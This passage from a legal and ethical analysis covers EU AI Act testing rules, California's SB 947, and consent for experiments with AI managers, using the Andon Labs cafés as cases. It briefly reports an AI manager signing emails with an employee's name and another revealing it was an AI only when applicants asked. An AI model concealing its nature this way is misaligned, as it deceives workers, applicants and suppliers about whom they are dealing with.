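The provider must appropriately protect subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. The clause does not mention people who are vulnerable because they need the money, although American review boards must consider them. Lawmakers knew about this kind of vulnerability, since the Act elsewhere bans certain harmful uses of AI that exploit a person's "specific social or economic situation". Most of the staff in a test of an AI manager are likely to be vulnerable in this way.

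The most demanding condition for an AI manager is that people must be able to effectively reverse and disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions. Next month's rota is easy to reverse but a dismissal is hard to undo, so the safest way to comply is for the AI only to propose dismissals and for a person to decide before any takes effect. The Act does not specify how complete a reversal has to be.

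### What subjects must hear before they agree

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out the consent rules. Before taking part, each subject must receive a clear explanation of the test's nature, aims and conditions, how long they will be in it and any inconvenience it may cause. The provider must tell them that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without detriment and without giving a reason. It must also explain how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. It must then date and document the consent and give the subject a copy.

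The Act defines informed consent as agreement by someone who knows everything about the test that is relevant to deciding whether to take part. Luna's and Anna's job interviews would both fail this standard.

Consent to the test is separate from consent to the use of personal data. A subject who withdraws can ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently, but withdrawal does not affect testing already carried out.

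It is doubtful that employees can consent freely. Even if they can, protecting their right to leave the test without detriment would require a human manager who could ensure that anyone who left kept the same hours and pay. In a small café, where each barista's shifts depend on everyone else's, a single withdrawal might mean that the manager has to take over the whole rota from the AI.

A test can go ahead without consent only in law enforcement, and only if asking for it would make the test impossible. Even then, the test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete the subjects' data afterwards. A company testing a high-risk system could not skip consent by arguing, as the Zurich researchers did about Reddit, that asking people would have spoiled the results.

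### Incidents and the authority's powers

A provider must report any serious incident during a test to the authority and act immediately to limit the harm. If it cannot do so, it must either suspend the test until it can or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends a test for this reason.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An unfair dismissal is not automatically a serious incident, but a discriminatory dismissal probably is. A rota that denies staff their legal rest might also qualify, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees workers daily and weekly rest.

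Authorities can demand information and inspect a test without warning, on site or remotely. Under *Article 76*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority can suspend or end a test, or order changes to any part of it, if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think the test breaks the conditions. Anyone can report a problem, including a barista or a wholesaler. The authority must give reasons for its decision and explain how the provider can challenge it.

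Unlike the University of Zurich's ethics committee, the market surveillance authority can stop an experiment that departs from its plan. Article 76 permits the authority to do this but does not set an error rate at which it must.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority supervises the development of an AI system under an agreed plan. Inside a sandbox, authorities can relax two of the conditions, the six-month limit and the protection of vulnerable subjects. Relaxing the time limit makes sense if officials are following the project closely. Close supervision may protect vulnerable subjects in other ways, but it is hard to think of a good reason for waiving their protection altogether. The Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

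### Ethical review, and tests on the road

Approval under Article 60 does not replace any ethical review that EU or national law requires, and Article 60 does not itself require one. A university testing an AI interviewer might need both Article 60 approval and an ethics committee's approval, while a company not covered by the research rules would need only Article 60 approval.

None of Article 60's conditions requires the authority to decide whether the expected knowledge justifies the risk to subjects, a judgment central to an American review board's work. The authority could therefore properly approve a safe, well-documented test with full consent from its subjects, even if the test would produce no new knowledge.

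The Omnibus added Article 60a for products in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles and aircraft, and moved machinery into that group. The European Commission expected wider testing to benefit key industries such as carmaking. A member state that chooses to allow these tests must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the provider and the relevant authority to agree on a plan. Because the authority must agree, its silence should not count as approval for these tests.

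ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* shows which parts of Article 60 carry over. They include informed consent, the time limit, qualified oversight and the right to withdraw, but not registration in the EU database or the condition that decisions must be reversible. Nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake too late, which may explain the second omission. But the pedestrians near a test car have not signed a consent form. Their protection depends on how well each national framework fulfils its general duty to ensure a high level of safety.

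### What applies now and what has been postponed

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Real-world testing and its supervision (Articles 60, 61 and 76) | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for Annex III systems, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

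The Omnibus left the testing articles in place but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in ordinary use. These duties include human oversight, record-keeping and the employer's duty to tell workers beforehand that they will be subject to such a system. EU lawmakers said they postponed the duties because work on technical standards and national authorities was behind schedule.

These rules give companies an odd incentive to skip real-world testing. A company now needs an approved plan and everyone's consent to test an AI manager, but it can put the same system straight into service without meeting the postponed duties until December 2027. Systems already in service by then remain largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

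It is also unsettled whether the testing rules in Article 60 apply yet. Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A company could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 60 has nothing to apply to before then. This argument is probably wrong, because Article 60 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and lawmakers are unlikely to have left it in force with no effect.

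The ban on inferring emotions already applies, whether a company calls its project a test or a business. An AI manager may not use the café's cameras to judge from baristas' faces whether they are cheerful enough, even if the baristas consent.

### Is an AI café manager high-risk?

Suppose an AI recruits staff for a café in Stockholm, schedules their shifts and can propose dismissing them. Mona, the AI manager at Andon Café, has a similar job. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations in Stockholm* reports that Mona also interviewed the applicants, and that one barista complained that Mona overlooked requests for time off.

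The system is almost certainly high-risk. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists recruitment, termination decisions and worker monitoring under the employment heading of Annex III, and recruitment alone would be enough to make the system high-risk.

The system would stay on the list even if a person made the final decision on a dismissal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give its interpretation of the rules. According to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026), a tool may be high-risk under the guidelines if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human decides. Luna clearly did that when it compiled a record of a worker's late arrivals and recommended dismissal.

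It is less clear whether scheduling software alone counts as high-risk. The Act covers the allocation of tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, which might not include a program that fills shifts purely by availability. However, Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, warns that the Commission presumes shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when these firms wrote about them, and the final version could be narrower.

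### Is the café a test or a business?

Andon Labs' own descriptions suggest that the café is a test. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it is billed as a "controlled experiment", and PYMNTS reports that the company considers it a controlled environment for finding failures rather than a commercial venture.

However, the Act defines a test more narrowly, as a temporary trial that aims, in part, to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Andon Labs does not seem to have announced that aim. In the spring, The Durango Herald reported that it was unclear how long the experiment would last, and the café was still open in November, seven months after it started.

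Under the Act, a company also puts a system into service when it uses its own system for its intended purpose. Andon Labs built Mona to run a café and uses it to run one with paid staff and paying customers. A trial avoids counting as "putting into service" only if it meets all the conditions for testing, so calling a café an experiment isn't enough without an approved plan. Andon Labs therefore probably put Mona into service in the spring of 2026, months before Article 60 applied.

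Andon Labs might instead rely on the Act's exemption for systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Its denial of commercial aims would help, but it also told Mona to run the café at a profit, and it sells coffee to the public, so it would have difficulty showing that research was its only purpose.

If Mona is in service, Andon Labs has no high-risk duties before December 2027 and may remain exempt afterwards. Changing Mona's underlying model again after that date might count as a significant change in design and end the exemption, but the Omnibus does not settle this. An AI company is unlikely to keep the same model for years, so the answer could determine how long the exemption lasts.

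A Swedish authority could take the opposite view, treat the café as an unapproved test and suspend it. It is not entirely clear which authority would do so. The government order *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (Regeringen) makes the post and telecom agency PTS responsible for policing banned AI practices in employment. A government inquiry proposed that PTS, the data protection authority and the financial regulator approve and supervise real-world tests (Utredningen om AI-förordningen, *Presentationsbilder vid pressträff 6 oktober 2025*, 2025). The proposed supplementary law would have applied from 2 August 2026, according to the Swedish law firm Setterwalls (2025). An operator in Stockholm should probably start by asking PTS whether silence counts as approval in Sweden. If OpenAI ran a café using its own model, the Commission's AI Office would generally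 supervise it instead.

### Who would have to consent?

If Andon Labs ran its next café as an approved test, the baristas would clearly be subjects. Applicants probably would be too, since the AI would be judging them. About 30 people applied for the job at the earlier café, according to Nextgov/FCW. The advertisement gave them good notice but did not ask for their consent. In a test, the operator would need documented consent from each applicant before the AI assessed them. It would also have to offer a human assessment to anyone who refused, because losing the chance of a job is a detriment.

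Suppliers and officials are probably not subjects under the Act, though an authority or court could decide otherwise. The Act defines a subject as a natural person who "participates" in the test, but does not explain what participation involves. A wholesaler's clerk who spends the morning correcting an AI's orders participates in the everyday sense. However, Article 61 is written for people who join for a known period and can ask for decisions about them to be reversed, and the employment heading of Annex III concerns workers, not suppliers. Getting a signed form from every clerk and driver would also make most tests of this kind impractical.

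Suppliers and officials who deal with the AI would still have some protection. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design their systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. An AI that signs its emails with an employee's name, as Mona did, defeats the purpose of that rule. Suppliers and officials could also report problems to the authority. The provider is liable under existing law for damage it causes during a test, although few people would sue over a small loss of time. Article 60's conditions do not specifically require a testing plan to consider these suppliers and officials.

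### Is it right to ask more of a test than of a product?

The EU's rules are the most complete legal scheme for the experiments described so far, because they combine review before testing starts, documented consent and an outside authority that can stop the test. They are weakest on when the provider must intervene, since only a serious incident obliges it to act.

Companies can fairly object that the rules are stricter for a short test on five people than for permanent use on five thousand. A test requires the participants' consent, but from December 2027 an employer that uses a high-risk system will only have to inform its workers. If testing is harder than deployment, some companies will skip it, and their staff will be managed by an untested system that they have no right to refuse.

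This objection will have a good answer only from December 2027, when new high-risk systems will have to meet the Act's requirements before they go into ordinary use. A system under test may not meet them yet, so its subjects accept a risk that later users should not face, and it is right to ask for their consent first. Until that date, an AI manager in ordinary use does not have to meet the requirements either, and its staff bear much the same risk without being asked for consent.

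The Act allows member states and collective agreements to give workers stronger rights, so Sweden or its unions could close this gap sooner. An operator can also follow the testing rules voluntarily. Andon Labs could have given its baristas a proper consent form, an end date for the experiment and a human manager for anyone who withdrew, whether or not the café was legally a test.

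## California's bills on dismissal by AI

California's new law on AI managers, SB 947, limits how an employer may use an AI's output when disciplining or dismissing someone. A company in the state can put an AI in charge of a shop without showing anyone a plan, and the law will not change that. The law applies equally to trials and finished products, so a company cannot avoid it by skipping the testing stage, as it can for now with most of the EU's rules.

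Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills. The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027, too late to cover the worker whom Andon Labs dismissed in August, but that dismissal is a good case for testing the law's wording.

### What SB 7 would have required

Both bills regulate "automated decision systems", which use AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. Under SB 7, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), an employer would have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before using such a system for decisions about matters such as pay, schedules, tasks or discipline. The notice would have covered the data the system used, who built it and any quotas it set.

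SB 7 would also have required employers to tell job applicants if software helped decide whom to hire. The bill would have been in force when Luna hired the staff of Andon Market in spring 2026, so Andon Labs would have had to disclose the AI in Luna's job listing or in a reply to each application. SB 947 has no such rule.

SB 7 would have banned employers from relying solely on the software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied primarily on it would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather any other relevant information.

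### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes Newsom's message vetoing SB 7. He agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers, but criticized the bill's "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California governor vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's briefing, gives basic scheduling software as an example of such a tool. A café that bought a rota program would have had to notify every barista in writing a month beforehand, even if a person still approved each rota. Newsom also objected to the bill's ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help employers reward good staff.

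The governor also wanted to see how well two sets of AI regulations, which state agencies had just finalised, worked before adding a law, according to Mondaq's *California governor vetoes bill that would have required employers to provide notice*. A small employer could reasonably object to a third set of rules before anyone had tested the first two. State law also forbids dismissing someone because of race, disability or another protected characteristic, whether or not software is involved.

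Discrimination law does little, however, for a worker fired because of a mistake. California employers generally need no reason to fire someone, so a dismissal based on a false attendance record may be legal. Supporters of the two bills were mainly trying to fill this gap.

### Errors and accountability

Many of the errors that supporters describe are easy for a person to spot. The committee's analysis repeats the case of a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them, so that some drivers lost a bonus. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. A supervisor who watched the video or listened to the call would probably see the problem within minutes,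 and that is little work compared with the harm of losing a job.

Unions and privacy groups also cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of all those surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. A commercial survey is weak evidence of the exact figure, but even a much smaller share would affect many workers.

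The other argument for SB 947 is accountability. A worker can ask a supervisor to explain a dismissal, and a court can question the supervisor under oath. McNerney told a hearing, in a transcript published by CalMatters, that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should make these decisions. Compassion is the least certain of the three, and at Andon Market the people were stricter than Luna. Human review can correct facts and identify who is responsible, but it may not make decisions kinder.

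### What legislators removed from SB 947

SB 947 dropped SB 7's requirement of notice before use, according to the committee's comparison of the bills, but early versions were stricter than SB 7 in other ways. The March 2026 version of the California Legislature's *SB 947* required an employer to have an independent investigation even when an AI only assisted in a dismissal. An early version also let workers sue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. By the end of June, legislators had removed the right to sue and limited the investigation requirement to cases where the employer relied primarily on the AI.

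The largest cuts to SB 947 came on 21 August, ten days before the final vote and a week after Andon Labs announced the dismissal. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions.

| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947 in July 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | 30 days for workers, and notice to applicants | None | None |
| Notice after a dismissal based primarily on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
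| Relying solely on AI | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Human review when relying primarily on AI | Examine the output and gather other relevant information | "Independent investigation" | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the AI's own data |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy, plus the AI's output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | No general ban | Banned for employment decisions | No general ban |
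| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Burden of proof | Not specified | Not specified | On the employer |

Removing contractors from the bill matters most to people who work through apps. The July version covered "deactivation", in which a company shuts a driver or courier out of its app, but the signed law does not.

The ban on predicting behaviour would have stopped employers from acting on forecasts of what a worker might do or believe. McNerney argued that nobody should be punished for something they had not done. The ban was too broad, since it also covered scheduling decisions and might have outlawed a program that predicts who will be absent during flu season. Legislators deleted it, though they could have limited it to discipline and dismissal. The signed law still forbids an employer to use software to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for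 exercising their legal rights. Read literally, this wording allows a company to predict which staff will join a union as long as it does not act against them. The committee's analysis describes a product that makes such predictions, with a "Union Vulnerability Index". A companion law, AB 1883, restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions.

The August changes also helped workers in one respect. Once someone shows that an employer used an AI in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the AI or that it followed the rules. This is fair, because the employer has the records. But legislators left a mistake in the clause. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although they had removed deactivation elsewhere and presumably meant dismissal. An employer could argue that a dismissal for poor sales is not disciplinary, so the burden of proof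 stays with whoever brought the case.

Business groups still opposed the bill, telling the committee in June that it would expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation and discourage tools that can reduce bias. After the August cuts, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce objected to compliance costs and penalties. Those costs now look modest, since a dismissal based primarily on AI requires one check and one letter. The objection that the law is too broad is stronger. A simple program that flags anyone who is late three times might count as an automated decision system, and because the law does not define "primarily", a shop owner who dismisses a flagged worker has to guess whether the decision was based primarily on the program.

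### Why he signed the second bill

The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate gave final approval by 28 to 10. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom said that AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families" and that California was "putting people at the center". His office said SB 947 was meant to ensure that real people review automated employment actions.

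These reasons would also have justified signing SB 7. Newsom more likely signed SB 947 because it left out the two provisions he had criticised most specifically, the notices before use and the limit on customer ratings. Politics may also have influenced him. Johnson reports that unions had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them.

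Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that the new laws were a breakthrough but that workers needed many more protections (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

### The Andon Market dismissal under the new law

If the same events happened in July 2027, Andon Labs would be the employer under SB 947. Luna's advice to dismiss the worker would be the output of an automated decision system, since the bill's definition includes recommendations. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has no exemption for small firms or experiments.

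Andon Labs would not have relied solely on Luna. People raised the matter, supplied a missing fact and approved the result, so the law's main ban would not apply.

It is much harder to say whether the company relied primarily on Luna. Calling the dismissal "Luna's decision" suggests that it did, but the company could point to those interventions and argue that its own staff made the decision. If that argument succeeded, the company would owe the worker no corroboration, notice or description of the data. The argument becomes easier to make the more people steer an AI towards a dismissal. A company could therefore attribute the decision to the AI in its publicity and to its staff before the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the law, though its press releases would be evidence against it.

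If Andon Labs relied primarily on Luna, it would have to direct a human to corroborate the decision. The person could easily do so by checking the attendance record to confirm the lateness. The company would then send the worker a separate letter in plain language, stating that it had relied primarily on an AI, that a human had corroborated the output, and whom to contact.

The worker could also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data Luna had used. It is unclear whether that description would include the instruction to consider if the worker was "really the right fit". The law defines employee data broadly enough to cover a remark about an employee, but a company could answer with a short summary of late arrivals and card purchases. The July version would have given the worker a right to the AI's specific output and any other evidence behind the decision.

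The law would mostly not apply to other parts of Luna's work, because it does not require human review of hiring, pay or schedules. It does forbid using an AI to break employment law, so Luna's seven-day working weeks could violate it if they were already illegal.

### Was the human an independent reviewer?

A person who prompts an AI, gives it a fact that changes its answer and then carries out its recommendation is not an independent reviewer in the ordinary sense. An Andon Labs researcher told Luna about the written warning. If the researcher had then cited that warning to corroborate Luna's recommendation, it would not have been independent evidence, because the recommendation was already based partly on it.

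The signed law appears to allow this. It requires "a human" but does not require that person to be independent, and it lets them use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". Evaluations, personnel files and interviews are only examples of what the person may consult. The signed law is weaker on this point than SB 7, which required the reviewer to look for other relevant information.

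Professional advisers have described a stricter duty. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, told employers that a manager would need to review evaluations, files and interviews. In *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), Employment Practices Solutions told them that the reviewer must use information from outside the system. Employers who follow this advice will treat their staff better than the text requires, but a worker could not hold them to it.

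Even the July version would not have settled the question, because it did not define "independent investigation". The committee's summary suggests it meant that a person should make their own inquiries instead of accepting the AI's output, which a researcher with an interest in the experiment could have done. California's privacy regulations, which apply mainly to larger businesses, have a more detailed test of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. People at Andon Labs could probably have met all three conditions, because none of them excludes a reviewer who helped to produce the recommendation.

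For the answer to be clearly no, the law would have to settle four points.

| What the law leaves open | A rule that would settle it | Effect at Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| When an employer relies "primarily" on an AI | Whenever the AI recommends a dismissal and the employer carries it out | The duty to review applies, whoever raised the matter |
| Who may review | Nobody who prompted the AI about the worker, gave it facts for the recommendation or has a stake in the experiment | The researcher is excluded, and probably the whole team |
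| What counts as corroboration | At least one source the AI did not use, and the worker's own account | The attendance record alone is not enough |
| Which output counts | The employer keeps every prompt and recommendation and shows them to the worker | The worker learns that Luna first proposed a warning |

The last rule deals with a problem that neither bill addressed. An employer that dislikes an AI's first answer can keep asking, with hints, until the AI recommends dismissal. The final answer may be easy to corroborate, and a reviewer who sees only that answer will not know about the earlier ones.

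A startup as small as Andon Labs might have nobody who meets the second rule, but it could pay an outside employment adviser for a few hours.

Business groups could fairly object that a human manager can dismiss someone on a hunch without any review, so these rules would penalise employers for consulting an AI. To limit this, legislators could apply the rules only to dismissals, and only where an AI routinely supervises the worker. A manager who asks a chatbot for advice once would then be exempt.

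### Who would enforce it

Enforcement is the weakest part of the signed law. Workers cannot sue under it, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) confirms. They have to persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act, and since the August amendments, the commissioner may enforce the law but no longer has to. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at San Francisco's minimum wage.

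A prosecutor or the commissioner can also seek punitive damages in court, which would worry a company more. The commissioner's power to order temporary relief during an investigation may help a dismissed worker most, because it could preserve the worker's position before their money runs out. But the worker has to suspect a violation before complaining, and an employer that decides it did not rely primarily on AI has no duty under this law to reveal that it used it.

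## Whose consent is needed, and when consent is not enough

Neither of California's bills would have let workers refuse an AI manager, and the EU requires their consent only while the system is being tested. The value of a person's consent depends on what they know when they give it and what they would lose by refusing. Both differ greatly between a job applicant, a patient and someone buying a candle.

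| Group | What to tell them | When | What refusing can cost | What the operator can offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | An AI will interview or rank them, as part of an experiment | In the advertisement | The chance of a job | A human interview |
| Employees | What the AI can decide, what it records and who will see the results | Before they accept the job, or before the AI takes over | Hours, goodwill or the job itself | Equal work under a human manager |
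| Patients | What the AI decides and whether a doctor checks it first | Before they enter any health details | A delay, and perhaps a fee | A doctor's decision before the medicine runs out |
| Customers | An AI runs the shop, and what it records | Before they enter, call or order | A trip to another shop | A person to deal with |
| Bystanders | The message comes from an AI, and how to reach a person | In the first message | Time, or a breach of duty for an official | A person's approval before the AI contacts them |

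The timing of disclosure matters most for applicants. Luna told some of them that it was an AI only if they asked, by which time they had already applied and were hoping for the job. Disclosing this in the job advertisement takes the operator almost no effort and lets people who object look elsewhere.

Whether patients can refuse the AI often depends on how long they would wait for a doctor. Patients in Utah can ask for a doctor instead of the AI. But if the AI renews a prescription in minutes and a doctor takes three weeks, someone with five blood pressure tablets left has little choice. The operator should guarantee a doctor's decision before the tablets run out, at the same price as the AI's.

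Bystanders can't agree to anything before the first message reaches them, so they depend on the limits that the operator sets on outgoing messages.

### Why an employee's signature may mean little

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (2020), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, stated in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* that an employee's consent is rarely free. Employees depend on their employer, so they are likely to fear a penalty for refusing even if nobody has threatened one. The Board doubted, for example, that employees could respond freely to a request to switch on cameras at work. It reasoned the same way about future employees, which would include applicants. Its predecessor, WP29, took a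 similar view and included freelancers.

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, not participation in experiments, and an employer can often rely on a legal ground other than consent. Doubtful consent therefore doesn't make an AI manager unlawful under the GDPR. But Article 61 of the AI Act requires a signed consent form for a test, and a barista asked to sign one for an AI manager feels the same pressure as one asked to accept a camera.

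The Board accepts an employee's consent in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. In a trial of an AI manager, the employer would similarly have to offer employees who refuse an equivalent job under a human manager, with the same pay, hours and prospects and a similar commute. A chain with 20 shops could do this more easily than a single shop, which might have to keep paying anyone who withdrew until the trial ended.

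Refusing is also easier if the employer doesn't find out. An outside contact, such as an employment adviser with no stake in the experiment, could collect the answers. In a large company that randomly assigns staff to AI or human managers, the contact could place everyone who refuses under a human manager, alongside staff assigned there at random, so the managers would not know who had refused. The researchers would need to leave the refusers out of the comparison, which the contact could arrange without naming them to the company. This can't work in a shop with three employees, where everyone would notice a refusal.

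A company can still reward people for taking part. Under *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, a shopper who withdraws consent and goes back to ordinary discounts has lost only a permissible incentive. By that reasoning, an operator could pay a weekly bonus during the trial and stop paying it to anyone who withdraws, as long as their normal wages and hours stay the same. The bonus should be modest, because a large one puts the most pressure on the people who most need money.

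The Board also wants separate consent for separate purposes. An employee might accept an AI manager but not want the operator to publish an account of their mistakes or replay their attendance record on other models, as Andon Labs did with the dismissed worker's case. If one signature covered all three, the employee could not agree to the manager and refuse the rest.

A company in Europe can't easily avoid these questions by calling its work research. Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) says that marketing staff who analyse how customers use their company's website are not doing scientific research, because the work serves only the company's commercial interests, has no independent review and adds nothing to shared knowledge. An operator that publishes what it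 learns about AI managers has a better claim to be doing research, but the lack of independent review would count against it.

These rules may change. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on GDPR amendments in October, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A European Trade Union Institute study, listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, found that the European Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

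### Agreement through a union or works council

Employees can bargain as a group over things that few of them would dare to refuse alone. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Swedish employees rely on unions instead. An employer with a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before making an important change, but can usually go ahead if the talks fail.

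A works council can ask for things that an individual consent form rarely offers, such as monthly error figures, a human manager on call or a ban on using camera footage for discipline. It can also hire an expert to read the plan. Its members have some legal protection against dismissal, which makes it easier for them to object.

But collective agreement does not protect everyone. A German workplace needs at least five permanent employees to elect a works council, so a shop as small as Andon Market would not qualify. Applicants have no vote, and the majority may have different interests from the people most at risk. Eight full-time employees might accept an AI that gives them regular hours by assigning all the unpredictable shifts to two part-timers.

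Whether a majority may bind someone who disagrees depends on the decision. Some working conditions have to be the same for everyone. A shop can't keep its old opening times or security cameras just for the one employee who prefers them, and a German works agreement binds every employee it covers, including those who dislike it. Similarly, it is reasonable for a majority to accept, on everyone's behalf, an AI that drafts the shared rota.

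Taking part in research is different, because an individual can usually stay out of it without stopping everyone else. A works council could agree to a trial on behalf of the staff, and an employee who objected could still have a human manager and keep their records out of the study. The AI Act requires each subject's consent anyway. A collective agreement should therefore be an additional condition for the trial, and individuals should still be able to refuse. In a workplace too small to run two systems, this right to refuse gives one person something close to a veto. That disadvantages the operator and colleagues who wanted the trial, but the operator can reduce the problem by choosing a larger workplace or recruiting staff who know about the AI from the start.

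### When a sign at the door is enough

A sign gives customers notice but doesn't obtain their consent, even if they read it and walk in. Silence, inactivity or merely proceeding with a service does not count as an active choice under *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*.

Notice is enough for most shopping, because someone who sees that an AI runs the shop can easily buy elsewhere. Asking every customer to sign a consent form would probably waste more of their time than the AI would. The shop has to post the notice where people can see it before they come in, and also give it on its website and at the start of phone orders.

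A "run by AI" sign is not enough when customers can't easily go elsewhere or when the AI does something they would not expect. A town's only pharmacy, for example, should have a person available. A shop that records customers' voices and uses them to test new models should ask first, because the sign doesn't disclose this. It should also ask before the AI sets a different price for each person or decides from camera images who looks like a thief. A customer whom the system wrongly accuses of stealing has become a subject of the experiment despite the sign, and needs a person who can correct the mistake on the spot.

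### When American rules allow researchers to skip consent

Researchers sometimes argue that even notifying people would ruin a study. The Common Rule lets an ethics committee waive consent if the study meets certain conditions. Most private companies don't have to follow the rule, but its conditions are a useful test of a plan for a secret trial.

Companies pay mystery shoppers to pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. Suppose a retailer tests an AI manager in a similar way. For three months, the AI sends staff their rotas and instructions under an invented human name, because the retailer thinks staff would behave differently if they knew it was an AI. The table compares this with a much smaller deception, in which an AI poses as a customer and phones a shop once to ask about its opening hours.

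| Condition for a waiver | AI poses as the manager | AI poses as a customer once |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to subjects is no more than minimal | Not if the AI can cut hours or discipline people | Yes, if no individual's result reaches the employer |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Doubtful | Probably |
| If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it | Probably, since a rota needs names | The researchers need no names |
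| The waiver will not harm subjects' rights or welfare | No | Probably |
| Researchers tell subjects more afterwards, where appropriate | Possible | Possible |

Human managers cut hours every day, but their mistakes are at least familiar. The retailer is running the trial because it doesn't yet know what mistakes the AI will make, so it can't assume that the AI adds no risks beyond those of ordinary life. The risk might be low enough if a person approved every rota and warning before it took effect.

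One argument against a secret trial is that staff would normally know they had an AI manager, so the trial would measure behaviour under conditions that will rarely exist. The retailer could ask staff in advance whether they would accept an undisclosed AI manager, as the Reddit researchers could have asked the forum's members. A committee can also approve a consent form that leaves out certain details, which is often better than no form.

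A stronger argument for waiving consent is that if only enthusiasts agree to take part, the results may not apply to everyone else. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, point out that committees customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would keep the results from showing how a policy works in practice. This is a good reason for a waiver when a hospital compares two safety posters, but not in the retailer's case, because a waiver still requires minimal risk.

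The secret manager also fails the condition on rights and welfare. An employee who believes the manager is human may tell it about a pregnancy or a debt. The retailer can explain the deception three months later, but the employee can't take back what they said or recover a shift they lost.

### The argument against asking everyone

Political scientists have run experiments without consent since at least the 1920s. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes the first known one, in which an investigator in Chicago randomly assigned districts to receive information about voter registration. Few people would want the investigator to have obtained every resident's signature before posting them a leaflet. Organisations often change their policies without asking anyone, and an experiment at least shows whether the change helped.

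Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, argued that people hold an experiment comparing two policies to a stricter standard than they apply to adopting either policy for everyone. In their example, the education company Pearson was criticized for randomly assigning schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Nobody seems to have minded when none of the software had them. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had added messages for everyone, it might have made its software worse without noticing.

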